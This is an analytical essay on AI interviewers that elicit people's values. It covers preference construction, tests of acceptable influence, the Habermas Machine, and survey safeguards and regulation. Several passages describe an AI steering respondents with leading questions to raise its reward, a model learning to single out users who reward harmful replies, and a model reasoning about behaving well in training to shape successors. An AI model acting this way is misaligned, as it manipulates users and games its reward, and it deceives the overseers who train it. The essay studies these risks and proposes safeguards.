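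A related problem arises when people are still finding out what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated an assistant that helps such a person choose between options. Help usually improved the results, but an assistant that ignored the fact that the person was still learning could do worse than no assistant.

Some current systems also change how people answer as a way to learn more. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that works out which features of a task a person's earlier teaching left unclear. It then asks the person to choose between options that would clarify those features, and adds an explanation that directs attention to them. In a user study, the targeted questions and the explanations each helped the robot recover the intended reward function, and they worked better together. The robot had nothing to gain from a particular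 answer. But an explanation that draws attention to a feature such as waiting time could also make people give it more weight, and a system that ignores this effect would wrongly attribute the added weight to the person's existing preferences.

### Cake or death

A learner could predict exactly how wording changes answers and still misunderstand what the answers mean. In Armstrong's "Cake or Death" argument, a machine doesn't know whether people value cake or death. People say cake if the question is dull and death if it is seductive enough. If the machine assumes that people always answer according to their values, both answers fit a preference for cake in worlds where someone asked the dull question and for death in worlds where someone asked the seductive one. A simple preference for cake or for death would fit only one of the answers.

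The machine can then ask whichever question leads to the outcome that is easier to deliver. It predicts the answers correctly, and because it is already sure of this strange preference, it expects neither question to change its beliefs. The Bayesian defence therefore doesn't apply. By the machine's account, asking the seductive question makes people really value death.

A less absurd version could arise in kidney allocation. Respondents might favour the patient who has waited longer when the questions are worded sympathetically, and the patient who would gain more years of life when they are worded plainly. A program could infer that people's values differ between the two kinds of interview. If its score depends on years of life gained, it would score higher by holding plain interviews, and it could defend each decision as exactly what the respondent wanted.

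Forbidding the machine to count its own questions as part of what people value is not enough. Once asked, a question is an event like any other, and people's preferences often depend on events for good reasons. Someone who wants a quiet hotel on a work trip may want a lively one on holiday. The machine can't tell from people's answers whether they have fixed values but are swayed by the wording, or have values that depend on the wording, because both explanations predict the same answers to every question.

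Designers have a fairly good way to block the machine's strange conclusion. For the learner to learn from answers, they must specify how a person's values produce them, and they would naturally assume that those values exist before the conversation and don't depend on it. But the learner then needs an accurate account of how wording sways people, or it will drift like the learner that went from 50% to 70%. It also has to treat every change of mind during the interview as an error, including changes prompted by good information.

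*Proper value learning through indifference* warns that a fairly weak machine could use leading questions to arrive at the values it prefers. It could even do this by choosing what order to process the evidence in, which people would find harder to detect.

### Which current systems have the incentive

Many training pipelines lack the incentive because the part that picks the questions doesn't benefit from any particular answer. The selection rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, for instance, aren't rewarded when the rater prefers one response to the other. When developers collect all the comparisons before training, the model also can't change the questions later.

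The separation is weaker when collection and training alternate, as in the Google DeepMind experiment that updated its model as labels arrived. The model is then trained on answers about its own responses. Still, this kind of training usually rewards each response only for its own score, so the model isn't rewarded for showing raters something that will make the next version of the reward model more lenient.

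Training is more likely to favour leading questions when developers reward the whole conversation, including the work that follows the question. Consider an invented example in which an assistant helps people find a care home and earns reward when the result meets the requirements they stated. It succeeds 95% of the time if someone accepts any nearby home with a vacancy, and 60% of the time if they also insist that their mother can keep her dog. If half of users mention the dog when asked neutrally, the assistant succeeds 77.5% of the time. If it instead asks "So the main thing is to find somewhere close and soon?" and only a fifth mention the dog, its success rate rises to 88%. Training would favour the second question in any case like this, and the assistant's measured performance would improve because it had learned less about what people wanted. A model that Williams and colleagues trained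 on simulated users' ratings learned a similar strategy, using the opening of a conversation to identify users who would reward harmful replies.

A developer could avoid this by scoring the result against what the user wanted before the conversation, but the developer would then need another way to find out what the user wanted. Checking the result with the user afterwards helps only if the conversation hasn't changed the user's mind.

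The incentive can also extend beyond a single conversation when developers use the answers to train later models, as Anthropic's terms for its interviews allow. Ordinary training doesn't reward the interviewing model for shaping its successor, so it doesn't directly encourage the model to try. The model would try only if it had preferences about the successor's values and recognised that its conduct could affect them.

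*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports some evidence of that kind of reasoning. It draws on records of routine tests at Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers. GLM-5.3, a language model, occasionally considered how its actions might shape future models. For example, it reasoned that training might reinforce any misbehaviour and make it more likely later. The researchers hadn't tried to elicit this reasoning, which appeared in tests that didn't mention training or future models. In some cases the model took it into account when deciding how to act.

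GLM-5.3 wasn't interviewing anyone, and the finding includes no case of it choosing or wording a value question to get a useful answer. The goals it was protecting also seemed, to the model, to be the ones its developers intended. Højmark and Newman are concerned that the same reasoning could help a model protect bad goals by behaving well until training ends. The finding also means that developers of an AI interviewer can no longer assume it will consider only the conversation it is in.

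The tests also can't show whether such reasoning changed what a model learned, because they measured GLM-5.3's behavior in evaluations. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit came from the model trying to work out how it would be scored in training. They want researchers to look for it throughout training as well as in the final model, and they urge developers who find it to report it publicly.

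## When changing someone's answer by asking is acceptable

A question can distort someone's values only if the person already had them. A surgeon who has thought for years about who should get a kidney has a view that a leading question could distort. Someone who has never considered the matter may have no view until the question comes up, so it is hard to say what an undistorted answer would be.

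On the measurement view, people's values exist before anyone asks about them, and a good question reads them without changing them, as a thermometer reads body temperature. On the construction view, people often form a preference while they answer. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* illustrates this view with a joke about a baseball umpire who says pitches are nothing until he calls them. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in a later book of the same name, suggest that people form preferences using whatever cues are available, including misleading ones.

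### Measuring a value or making one

The best-known evidence that people construct preferences when asked comes from an experiment Lichtenstein and Slovic ran in a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other was a long shot, with a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when people named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% set a higher price for the long shot.

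Random mistakes can't explain this, because they would produce reversals in both directions. Judging from the figures, only about 11% of the people who chose the long shot did not give it the higher price. Slovic's explanation is that asking about price draws attention to the amounts of money. In a later study, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes instead of cash. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding with experiments designed around thirteen possible objections, but the reversals persisted.

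Someone who holds the measurement view can reply that one of the two questions was biased. But it is hard to say which, since neither choosing nor pricing obviously reveals the true preference.

There is also evidence for the measurement view. Reversals eventually disappeared in experimental markets where people repeated the task, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, people rarely changed their answers to easy pairs, which would be surprising if they were inventing a preference each time. But nobody gets feedback or is penalized for a wrong answer about kidneys. Training people to be consistent could also give them a preference they didn't have before.

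The two views are probably right about different questions. The casino bets were equally good on average, while the easy kidney pairs were not close. Active learning favours close calls, so it asks many of its questions where people are most likely to be forming a preference as they answer.

If people construct their answers, there must still be better and worse ways to help them do it. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) compares the task to architecture rather than archaeology and proposes a "building code" of guidelines for doing it well. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* tested such a procedure with two oyster habitat managers. The managers' answers seemed free of the prominence effect, a tendency to give the most important consideration extra weight when choosing, but two people are too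 few to show that the procedure works in general.

A well-constructed preference may also be short-lived. Simon (2008) concludes that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand, and that the preferences don't constrain later decisions. This is a problem for a developer who wants to use one interview to guide a system for years.

### Four tests of a follow-up question

Suppose a woman tells an AI interviewer that she wants to be more productive. When it asks what that would make possible, she says more time with her family. Some people's answers changed in this way in Claude's interviews for Anthropic, and it isn't clear whether the follow-up questions uncovered their priorities or shaped them. A test of acceptable influence would be useful because it might work even when this is unclear.

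One test is whether she endorses the change on reflection. If she still says a week later that family is what she wants the time for, the question seems to have helped her. But people can endorse a change that nobody should have made, as when participants in the choice-blindness experiment defended the opposite of their own opinions. Few people would take back an answer that favors their family, so she might endorse this change even if work matters more to her. Asking her to reflect also means asking another question, and its wording could influence her answer too.

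A stricter test is whether she would endorse the same answer under other wordings. The interviewer could have asked what she enjoys about doing her job well, which invites her to talk about skill or pride. Hearing one question could affect her answer to the other, so researchers would need a split-ballot experiment, which gives each wording to a different random group. Suppose 60% of people switch to family after one wording and 20% after the other. At most 20% would switch after both, so at least two-thirds of the switches under the first wording fail the test, although researchers can't tell which ones.

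This test also rejects some good questions. If the interviewer mentions to a respondent that her daughter leaves home in two years, the respondent may change her answer for a good reason that no other wording brings up. The test can also miss an assumption that all the wordings share, such as the idea that people must want productivity for the sake of something else.

Another possible test is whether she knew what the questioner was doing. The interviewer might tell her at the start that it will look for purposes behind her answers and that people often revise their answers. This test rules out influence that works only in secret. But if a model learned in training to ask a question because of the answers it gets, even the developer may not be able to tell her why it asks. The test is also too strict in some cases, since a friend who asks the same question over coffee does nothing wrong by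 not explaining why.

The last test is whether the person answering could have refused. She might skip the question, or say she simply likes being good at her job. People do refuse machines in these ways, as some students did in the comparison by Guven and colleagues. But she can only refuse an influence she notices. If the system discards replies it can't classify, refusing also removes her from the results.

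A follow-up that passed all four tests would be much easier to defend than one that passed only the first, although the person endorsing the change would already have been changed by it.

### Which version of the person should judge

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem with a model in which an AI system's actions can change the person's reward function. If θₜ is the person's state of mind at time t, the same events can get a different score R from each θ. Over H steps, a designer could maximise any of these totals:

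- **Earlier self:** sum over t of R(events at t, judged by θ₀)
- **Final self:** sum over t of R(events at t, judged by θ_H)
- **Current self at each step:** sum over t of R(events at t, judged by θₜ)

Suppose an assistant saves the woman some time each week. It can help her produce more, which she values at 10 points a week, or it can ask the follow-up and keep her evenings free, which she values at 6. A week after the question, her values change, so that free evenings are worth 12 points and extra output is worth 4. If the assistant never asks, her values stay the same. Over four weeks, the totals are:

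| Whose values count | Help her produce more | Ask, then free her evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Her earlier self | 40 | 24 |
| Her final self | 40 | 48 |
| Her current self each week | 40 | 42 |

The assistant should ask if it goes by her final values, but not if it goes by her earlier ones. If it judges each week by the values she holds that week, asking is better over four weeks but worse over two, where it scores 18 and not asking scores 20.

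Scoring a system by a person's final values gives it a reason to steer them towards values that are easy to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues note that standard RLHF resembles this, because raters judge a response after it has affected them. Scoring by the person's earlier values can instead lock them into those values. A therapy chatbot that followed a user's initial preferences might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the user would otherwise have come to question. Scoring by earlier values also doesn't prevent influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so the assistant pushes him to become one, and he then hates it.

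Carroll and colleagues also consider allowing a system's behaviour only if every reward function the person has or could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction. In the example above, both options pass if inaction means having no assistant and scores zero. If inaction means having an assistant that helps her produce more and never asks, free evenings fail, because her earlier self would rate them 16 points below inaction. The result depends on what counts as inaction, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge is hard to define in practice.

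The requirement can also be too cautious. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this beforehand but would be glad of it afterwards, so the system can satisfy both versions of him only by doing nothing. That seems right for conspiracy theories, but the same rule could block a good teacher. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each either permits undesirable influence or is too risk-averse.

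Their examples are tiny and show only that such failures are possible. The model also assumes that the designer knows how a person's values will change, which makes the problem easier than it is. Even with that knowledge, the numbers may not be enough to decide whether the change is acceptable. The table would be the same if the question had moved someone from valuing family to valuing productivity, and many people would find that change more troubling.

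The model cannot directly represent what people want to happen to their own values. Someone might want an interviewer to challenge her, even if she can't yet say which values she hopes to end up with. That wish would be a good reason to ask the follow-up, and a developer could find out about it before the interview.

### Interviews that aim for wiser values

Some researchers use questions to develop people's values on purpose. For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) recruited 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each considered how ChatGPT should answer one of three requests. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. Another was about a boy who refuses to do his homework, and the third was about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on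 6 January 2021.

A GPT-4 chatbot asked participants what they would pay attention to in making such a choice. If someone replied with a slogan, it could ask what good thing the slogan was meant to protect, or ask for a story from the person's life. It then wrote a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to, which the participant could edit. The researchers report that 97% of participants arrived at a card, including some who began with statements such as "Abortion is murder".

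The cards became points in a moral graph, where arrows lead from one value to another that people consider wiser in a particular context. GPT-4 wrote stories about imaginary people who had moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. If most said yes, the graph gained an arrow. It had 85 values and 100 arrows in total. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for web pages, which ranks a value highly if arrows lead to it from other highly ranked values.

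Participants mostly approved of the process; 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position. There was also some evidence that the graph can identify relevant experience. "Informed Autonomy", the most common value among women who had had or considered an abortion, rose to the top of the PageRank results as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count.

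The arrows are weaker evidence of wisdom than the approval figures suggest. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so the votes partly measure how convincing its stories were. People's tendency to agree could also create arrows. If opinion about two values were evenly split, an agreement bias of 14 points, as in one of Hill and Roberts's questions, would produce 64% yes answers whichever direction the story ran. Showing other participants the reverse story would test this. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model could bias the results and suggest replacing its stories with real ones from participants' conversations.

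The interview also relies on a contested view of values, in which a slogan covers something more personal. That is often reasonable, but someone who believes abortion is wrong in all circumstances might end up with a card about helping the girl find wise advisers, which omits their belief that abortion is wrong. Participants whose first answers were ideological felt as well represented as the others, but this is also a test of endorsement and has the same weakness.

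*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) builds on this work by proposing structured descriptions of values like these as a common language for AI systems and institutions, partly to avoid collecting blanket statements such as "pro-life" or "pro-choice". If institutions adopted such descriptions, any slant in the interviews would affect those institutions as well as a chatbot's replies.

### A machine for finding common ground

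People expect public deliberation to change minds. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* gives the example of kidney allocation in the United States, where a 20-year process with rounds of public consultation led to a new formula with ten variables.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built a much faster system, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group, usually five people, each write an opinion in private. A language model drafts many group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to simulate an election, and the members then rank the leading statements themselves. They then criticize the winner in writing, and the system produces revised statements for another vote.

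In a test with 75 groups, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals. The machine also changed opinions. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of an issue, and that gap grew by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person switching sides can change the gap by 40 points, so eight points is about one net switch in every five discussions.

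A control experiment makes this result more informative than most of the evidence on AI interviewers. Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement didn't increase, so reading other views wasn't enough to produce the effect. But people converged similarly when a human mediator had written the preferred statement, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than the AI specifically.

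A representative sample of 200 people from the UK then used the system to discuss nine issues. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between statements that leaned towards one side and movement to that side. However, the estimate was in the direction that bias would produce, and the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

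The machine does fairly well on the test of refusal, because participants can object and their objections affect the statements. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which rose to 0.36 after the criticisms. Still, the majority grew in 29–32% of discussions and the minority in only 20–26%, so some people may simply have been conforming.

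Participants also knew that an algorithm had written the statements. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg doubt that this was enough. They argue that people may have trusted the system because they misunderstood design choices such as how it ranks statements (MINT Lab summarises their letter in *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*). If so, participants did not understand how the system was influencing them.

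Other critics object to the goal of consensus. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* argues that by treating convergence as proof of success, the designers decided in advance that democracy aims at consensus. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the critic Volpe says that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* examines the idea of democracy that the design assumes.

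Tessler and colleagues have a partial answer. They trained an AI system to write statements that people would endorse, not to change anyone's opinion, and a group can endorse a statement that fairly describes its disagreement. But the training still rewards endorsement, so it doesn't encourage statements that most members would dislike at first and later find useful.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* also warns that the model may predict rankings less accurately for some people, such as those who don't write in standard English. The simulated election would then misrepresent them before they saw any statements. *Habermolt* (2026) delegates the deliberation itself to AI representatives, because people otherwise have to keep reading and writing as the discussion develops. When a representative changes its position, the person it represents may not have changed theirs, so someone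 would still have to ask that person whether they accept the result.

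## Safeguards and what they cost

Developers must detect an influence on people's answers before they can judge whether it is acceptable. Many of the safeguards that could apply to AI systems come from survey researchers, who have spent decades trying to detect or limit the influence of human interviewers. Each safeguard addresses only some errors, and several add back some of the work that the AI saved.

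### Random control questions

A control question is one the system draws at random, ignoring the respondent's earlier answers. If 10% of the questions in a twenty-question interview about kidneys are control questions, each person judges about two randomly drawn pairs of patients. The system asks the control questions at random points in the interview and logs the probability with which it chose every question.

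The developer fits a model to the other answers and checks how well it predicts the control answers. Suppose the model's probabilities imply that it should get 90% of them right, but it gets only 75%. With 200 control answers from different people, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points, so the model must be wrong about something. It may still fit the adaptive answers well, because those answers mostly concern the kinds of pairs it was built on.

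Control questions can also reveal what a system never asks. In the earlier hospital example, random pairs would separate years of life from waiting time and dependents, which the program's own pairs never did.

An analyst can use the log to weight answers by how likely the system was to ask each question, but the weights can become unmanageable. With 4,950 possible pairs and a 10% random share, each pair has a 1 in 49,500 chance of being drawn as a control at any step. Analysing the control answers separately is usually simpler, since every pair had the same chance of being among them.

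The drawback of asking random questions is that the system usually learns less from them than from well-chosen ones. Simulations by Keswani and colleagues support keeping some random questions, although they didn't test keeping only a small share.

Control questions don't reveal a slant in the wording if the adaptive questions share it. They also can't reveal a value that is missing from the whole list, such as past kidney donation. Asking everyone whether the survey left out anything important would partly fill this gap.

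### A question bank written by people

An AI interviewer can pick its questions from a bank that people have written and tested in advance, and read each one word for word. As long as it follows this rule, it can't invent a premise or make the wording more sympathetic.

*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a report by a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), rates the risk of an AI interviewer by how much freedom it has. The risk is low if the AI only switches between text and speech, moderate if it translates or paraphrases, and high if it can write new questions, change question wording or influence the flow of the survey. By this standard, a system that uses active learning is high-risk even with a fixed bank of questions, because it decides which question comes next.

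AI interviewers can handle long fixed questionnaires. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a field study in which an AI voice interviewer conducted a 123-question survey that took respondents about half an hour. Three of the four researchers work for a private company, VKL Research. Developers still need to test whether their own system keeps to the script. Rothschild and colleagues give the example of an interviewer that records "often" when a respondent says "most of the time", because that is the nearest option. They suggest rerunning the same test conversations periodically, since a model's behaviour can change.

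A fixed question bank takes staff time to write and rules out follow-up questions tailored to the respondent. It is unclear how much is lost without these follow-ups. Rothschild and colleagues cite an experiment with 1,200 people in which follow-ups written by an AI made answers more specific and detailed. But Su and colleagues found no clear advantage over fixed questions, and Tirumala and colleagues call the research on the quality and usefulness of such follow-ups inconclusive.

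Olson and colleagues note that many survey researchers also doubt the value of reading questions verbatim when they are sensitive or complicated, where human interviewers often depart from the script. Value questions are often both. If a respondent misunderstands "years gained" and the interviewer isn't allowed to explain it, that respondent will answer a different question from those who understood the term, even though they all heard the same wording.

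A system can still steer people by choosing selectively from a fair question bank, or by praising some answers before asking the next question. If the bank itself is slanted, the slant affects everyone who is asked its questions. Developers could reduce that risk by having people on opposite sides of an issue approve each question.

### The cost of checking one wording

A developer can use split-ballot experiments to measure the effect of an AI interviewer's wording or question order. The main cost is the number of people needed. If about half of respondents choose each answer, the earlier formula for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of d, at the 5% significance level, gives

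n = 15.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 / d²

people per wording. For a shift of 5 percentage points, d is 0.05 and n is about 1,570, or 3,140 people in total. For a 3-point shift, n is about 4,360, or 8,720 in total.

Whether control questions add a large burden depends on how many questions active selection saves. If a system needs 20,000 well-chosen questions, making control questions 10% of the total adds another 2,222. The table shows how many questions the project still saves compared with random selection if the wording checks also require extra questions.

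| Questions needed with random selection | Saved before any checks | Saved with 10% control questions | Also checking for a 5-point shift | Checking for a 3-point shift instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 180,000 | 177,800 | 174,600 | 169,100 |
| 40,000 | 20,000 | 17,800 | 14,600 | 9,100 |
| 24,000 | 4,000 | 1,800 | −1,400 | −6,900 |

The top row shows the tenfold saving that Asghari and colleagues reported in preference training, although choosing questions accounted for only part of it. With a saving that large, developers have little reason to skip the checks. In the bottom row, control questions alone use up more than half the saving, and a single wording check takes more than what remains. Where active selection saves nothing, as Oh and colleagues generally found, every check is extra work.

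Control questions can also test the effect of wording if each is written in the same two styles, such as plain and sympathetic. With 2,222 answers from different people, a developer would have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of about 6 points between the styles. This would make the separate 5-point check largely unnecessary, but it wouldn't show which questions caused the shift.

For smaller projects, recruiting enough people can be harder than asking enough questions. In the 2020 kidney survey, 289 people each judged 28 pairs of patients. Since 16 well-chosen comparisons are enough to rank the eight patients if people are consistent, active selection could have saved at least 12 comparisons per person, or 3,468 across the survey. That is slightly more than the 3,140 answers needed to check one wording for a 5-point shift, but those answers have to come from almost eleven times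 as many people as took the survey. Splitting the original 289 people between two wordings would reliably detect only shifts of about 16 points or more.

Checking many wordings also produces false alarms. If a developer tests 20 questions and wording affects none of them, on average one test will still be significant at the 5% level. Lowering the significance level to 0.25% compensates for this, but raises the sample needed to detect a 5-point shift to about 2,990 people per wording.

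When a check finds a difference, the developer can report both results, or average over several wordings so that no single phrase decides the outcome. Neither corrects an assumption that all the wordings share. This kind of check is well established in surveys of the public, and the case for using it to audit AI interviewers rests mainly on that experience.

### Several AI interviewers

Randomly assigning people to different AI interviewers can show how a model's manner, comments and choice of follow-up questions affect their answers. Rothschild and colleagues recommend treating each configuration of a model as a separate interviewer and measuring how much of the variation in answers comes from differences between configurations. New instructions or a new version of the model would therefore count as a new interviewer.

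The same respondents can serve in several checks. Suppose 3,140 people each get one of two wordings, one of two question orders and one of two interviewers, all chosen independently at random. About 1,570 people then get each wording, each order and each interviewer, so the developer can test each of the three for a 5-point effect with no more people than one test would need. Testing whether the effect of wording differs between the interviewers would take many more people, about 12,560 to detect a 5-point difference.

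Frantzi and colleagues' experiment on feminism shows that such designs can work with AI, although they deliberately made two of their versions of GPT-4o one-sided. Guven and colleagues compared AI and human interviewers, but with far too few students to detect a shift of a few points.

Voice is another thing to randomise, because if a system matches voices to respondents, the effect of the voice gets mixed up with real differences between groups. Tirumala and colleagues point out that many systems can select a voice for each call, perhaps to suit the respondent's demographics, and that at the time nobody had tested the effect.

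Running several AI interviewers means paying for, testing and maintaining each one. Comparing them can't reveal a slant they all share. Giving a random group a written form with no AI would help reveal it, though people may also answer differently because they are reading instead of talking.

### Probability samples

In a probability sample, researchers select people from a list or another defined source so that each person in it has a known, non-zero chance of selection. For questions about kidney allocation, they might draw names at random from a register of adults. The AI system can still choose what to ask each person, but it can't concentrate on the people who are easiest to learn from.

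Probability samples usually cost more per interview than volunteer samples. Suppose a project can afford either 10,000 volunteers or a probability sample of 1,000, and opinion is evenly divided. Random error is typically about 0.5 percentage points for the volunteers and 1.6 for the probability sample. If the volunteers' views differ from the public's by 5 points, the probability sample will usually be much closer to the truth. The volunteers are the better choice only if that difference is less than about 1.5 points, and the project can't measure it from the volunteers alone.

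A good sample can still give skewed results if many people decline or leave early, and it doesn't fix problems with question wording. The argument for probability samples comes from survey practice. The European Survey Research Association warned in *Reporting on Opinion Polls in the Mass Media* (2026) that the quality of opinion polls is declining as online surveys without probability samples spread. AI interviewers could worsen this problem by making very large samples of volunteers cheap.

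### A questioner with nothing to gain

A developer can remove the incentive to steer people's answers by separating the system that asks the questions from any system that benefits from the answers. The questioner's score must not depend on which answer people give, and its developer must not train it or its successors on the answers. An outside organisation could run the interviews with another company's model and pass on only the results.

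Even a score for accuracy can create an incentive to change people's views. If a developer rewards an interviewer when its summary predicts what the person says the next day, the interviewer could improve its score by talking people into simpler, more predictable views. A safer test would compare the summary with answers the person gave on a fixed form before the conversation. This is similar to the counterfactual approach, in which the system gains only by predicting the results of a process it can't influence.

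Keeping the questioner separate means it can't learn from its interviews, so it may keep asking questions that confuse people. The developer also has to pay for a second system and give up some useful training data. The case for separation comes from reward-learning theory and from simulations, such as those by Williams and colleagues, that show what can happen without it.

Human surveys face similar conflicts of interest. The European Commission runs a regular opinion survey, the Eurobarometer, and has an obvious interest in answers that favour European integration. Höpner and Jurczyk argue in *How the Eurobarometer Blurs the Line between Research and Propaganda* that the choice and framing of the survey's questions systematically produce such answers. They criticise leading questions and unbalanced answer options, among other things.

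Separation doesn't prevent accidental bias. A model with no stake in the result can still have a sympathetic style, and an outside organisation may want to please the company that hired it.

### Respondents who correct the summary

Showing people a summary of their views lets them correct a system that has misunderstood them or turned indecision into a firm preference. The joint code of the International Chamber of Commerce and ESOMAR, a global research industry association, requires researchers to let people amend their personal data where feasible (ICC/ESOMAR, 2025). Klingefjord and colleagues let participants edit their values cards. But in the choice-blindness experiment, people often failed to notice that their own moral opinions had been reversed, which suggests that they would miss many errors in a summary.

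A developer can estimate how many by planting some. Suppose a random tenth of summaries contain one deliberate error, and respondents correct 40% of these errors. If they also correct 6% of the ordinary summaries, the estimated share of ordinary summaries that contained an error is

6% / 0.40 = 15%,

so about 9% are still wrong after the review. This assumes that planted errors are as easy to notice as real ones. The estimate is also rough. With 100 planted errors, the true rate of noticing them could be anywhere from about 30% to 50%, which would put the share of faulty summaries between 12% and 20%.

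Secretly planting errors would be hard to defend, since AAPOR tells researchers not to mislead participants unnecessarily. The researchers could instead tell everyone beforehand that some summaries contain a deliberate mistake, then restore the correct version afterwards. The warning might also make people read more carefully.

Review takes each person a minute or two and catches only errors in the record. If a leading question has changed what someone thinks, an accurate summary will describe the changed view and the person will approve it.

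### Published transcripts and question logs

Publishing the interviews lets outsiders look for problems that the developer missed or preferred not to find. Rothschild and colleagues describe the full archive as the main way to assess afterwards whether an AI interviewer treated respondents comparably, and they ask researchers to state whether the archive can be released. A useful log would also contain the model version, its instructions, the wording it used, and the questions it considered but didn't ask. Without those unasked questions, an outsider might read hundreds of fair questions and not notice that a comparison was missing.

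Rothschild and colleagues say that reviewing every AI interview is impractical or impossible, and in one of their examples people review a random 10%. For a study as large as Anthropic's, that would be about 8,050 transcripts, or more than 1,300 hours of reading at ten minutes each. But the chance of finding a common problem depends on the number of transcripts people read, not the percentage. If an interviewer asks an improper question in 1% of interviews, a random sample of 300 transcripts has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Reading that sample takes about 50 hours, whether the study has 3,000 interviews or 80,000. For the same chance of finding a problem that affects one interview in a thousand, people would need to read about 3,000 transcripts.

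An AI reviewer could read everything, but Rothschild and colleagues advise against relying only on language models to evaluate other language models. A reviewer that shares the interviewer's slant might classify a leading question as neutral.

Privacy limits what researchers can publish. A person who explains their view on kidney donation may mention a hospital, a rare illness and a brother's job, which together identify them even without a name. Removing these details takes work and may hide what prompted a follow-up question. A developer could let independent auditors read the full transcripts and publish only the question log.

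### What survey bodies require

AAPOR's *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which its members amended in June, requires researchers to disclose the exact wording of the questions behind their results, any earlier material likely to have influenced the answers, and any instructions to chatbots. They must also name the sponsor and say whether they used a probability sample. If they used AI to collect or process data, they must say what it did and at which steps people checked it, or state that they don't know.

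The code forbids researchers from knowingly choosing methods that yield misleading conclusions and from disguising campaigning as research, but it has no rule that specifically names leading questions. A developer who deliberately programmed a leading question would presumably break these rules. It is less clear what they require of a developer whose model learned to ask one without anyone noticing.

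The ICC/ESOMAR code likewise requires researchers to distinguish research clearly from actions intended to change someone's attitudes. They must tell people at the start if a synthetic persona (a digital imitation of a person) will collect the data. When they publish results, they must disclose any significant role AI played and how far people oversaw it. They must also declare conflicts of interest to the client, which is of little use if the client is the AI developer that stands to gain.

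This code doesn't name leading questions either. The older ESOMAR/WAPOR *Guideline on Opinion Polls and Published Surveys* (2014) comes closer by banning push polling, which is campaigning disguised as a poll, and telling researchers to indicate where a key question came in the survey if earlier questions could affect how people understood it. More guidance on AI may follow, since ESOMAR launched an alliance in September 2026 to develop it (Daily Research News, *Esomar Launches 'AI Alliance'*, 2026).

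These are self-regulatory rules for research. An assistant that asks a user about care homes isn't conducting a survey, so the rules are unlikely to apply to it.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems outright. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission's guidelines on it are not binding. The Bundesnetzagentur, in *Prohibited practices*, explains that several conditions must all hold. The Bundesnetzagentur is a German regulator. As DLA Piper (2025) sets them out, the system must:

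- use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect
- do so by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made
- be reasonably likely to cause that person or someone else significant harm as a result.

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, as the law firm Freshfields notes.

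Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation requires intent, which matters for a model that learned to ask leading questions by trial and error. DLA Piper reads the Commission's draft guidelines as requiring no human intent to deceive, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also concludes that the ban applies even if no one intends to manipulate. But Privacy World (2025), in *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, reads the guidance on purposeful manipulation as covering only cases where the provider or user intends significant harm.

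The harm threshold probably excludes most leading value questions, because a survey respondent who gives a slightly different answer usually loses nothing. Even hidden influence can fall below the threshold. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists subliminal encouragement to stop smoking among the practices the Commission considers unlikely to cause significant harm. An assistant that steered someone into a ruinous care-home contract would be a stronger case for prohibition. If distorted answers led to a kidney policy that harmed patients, a regulator would have to show that the questions impaired the respondents' decisions and that the harm was a likely result.

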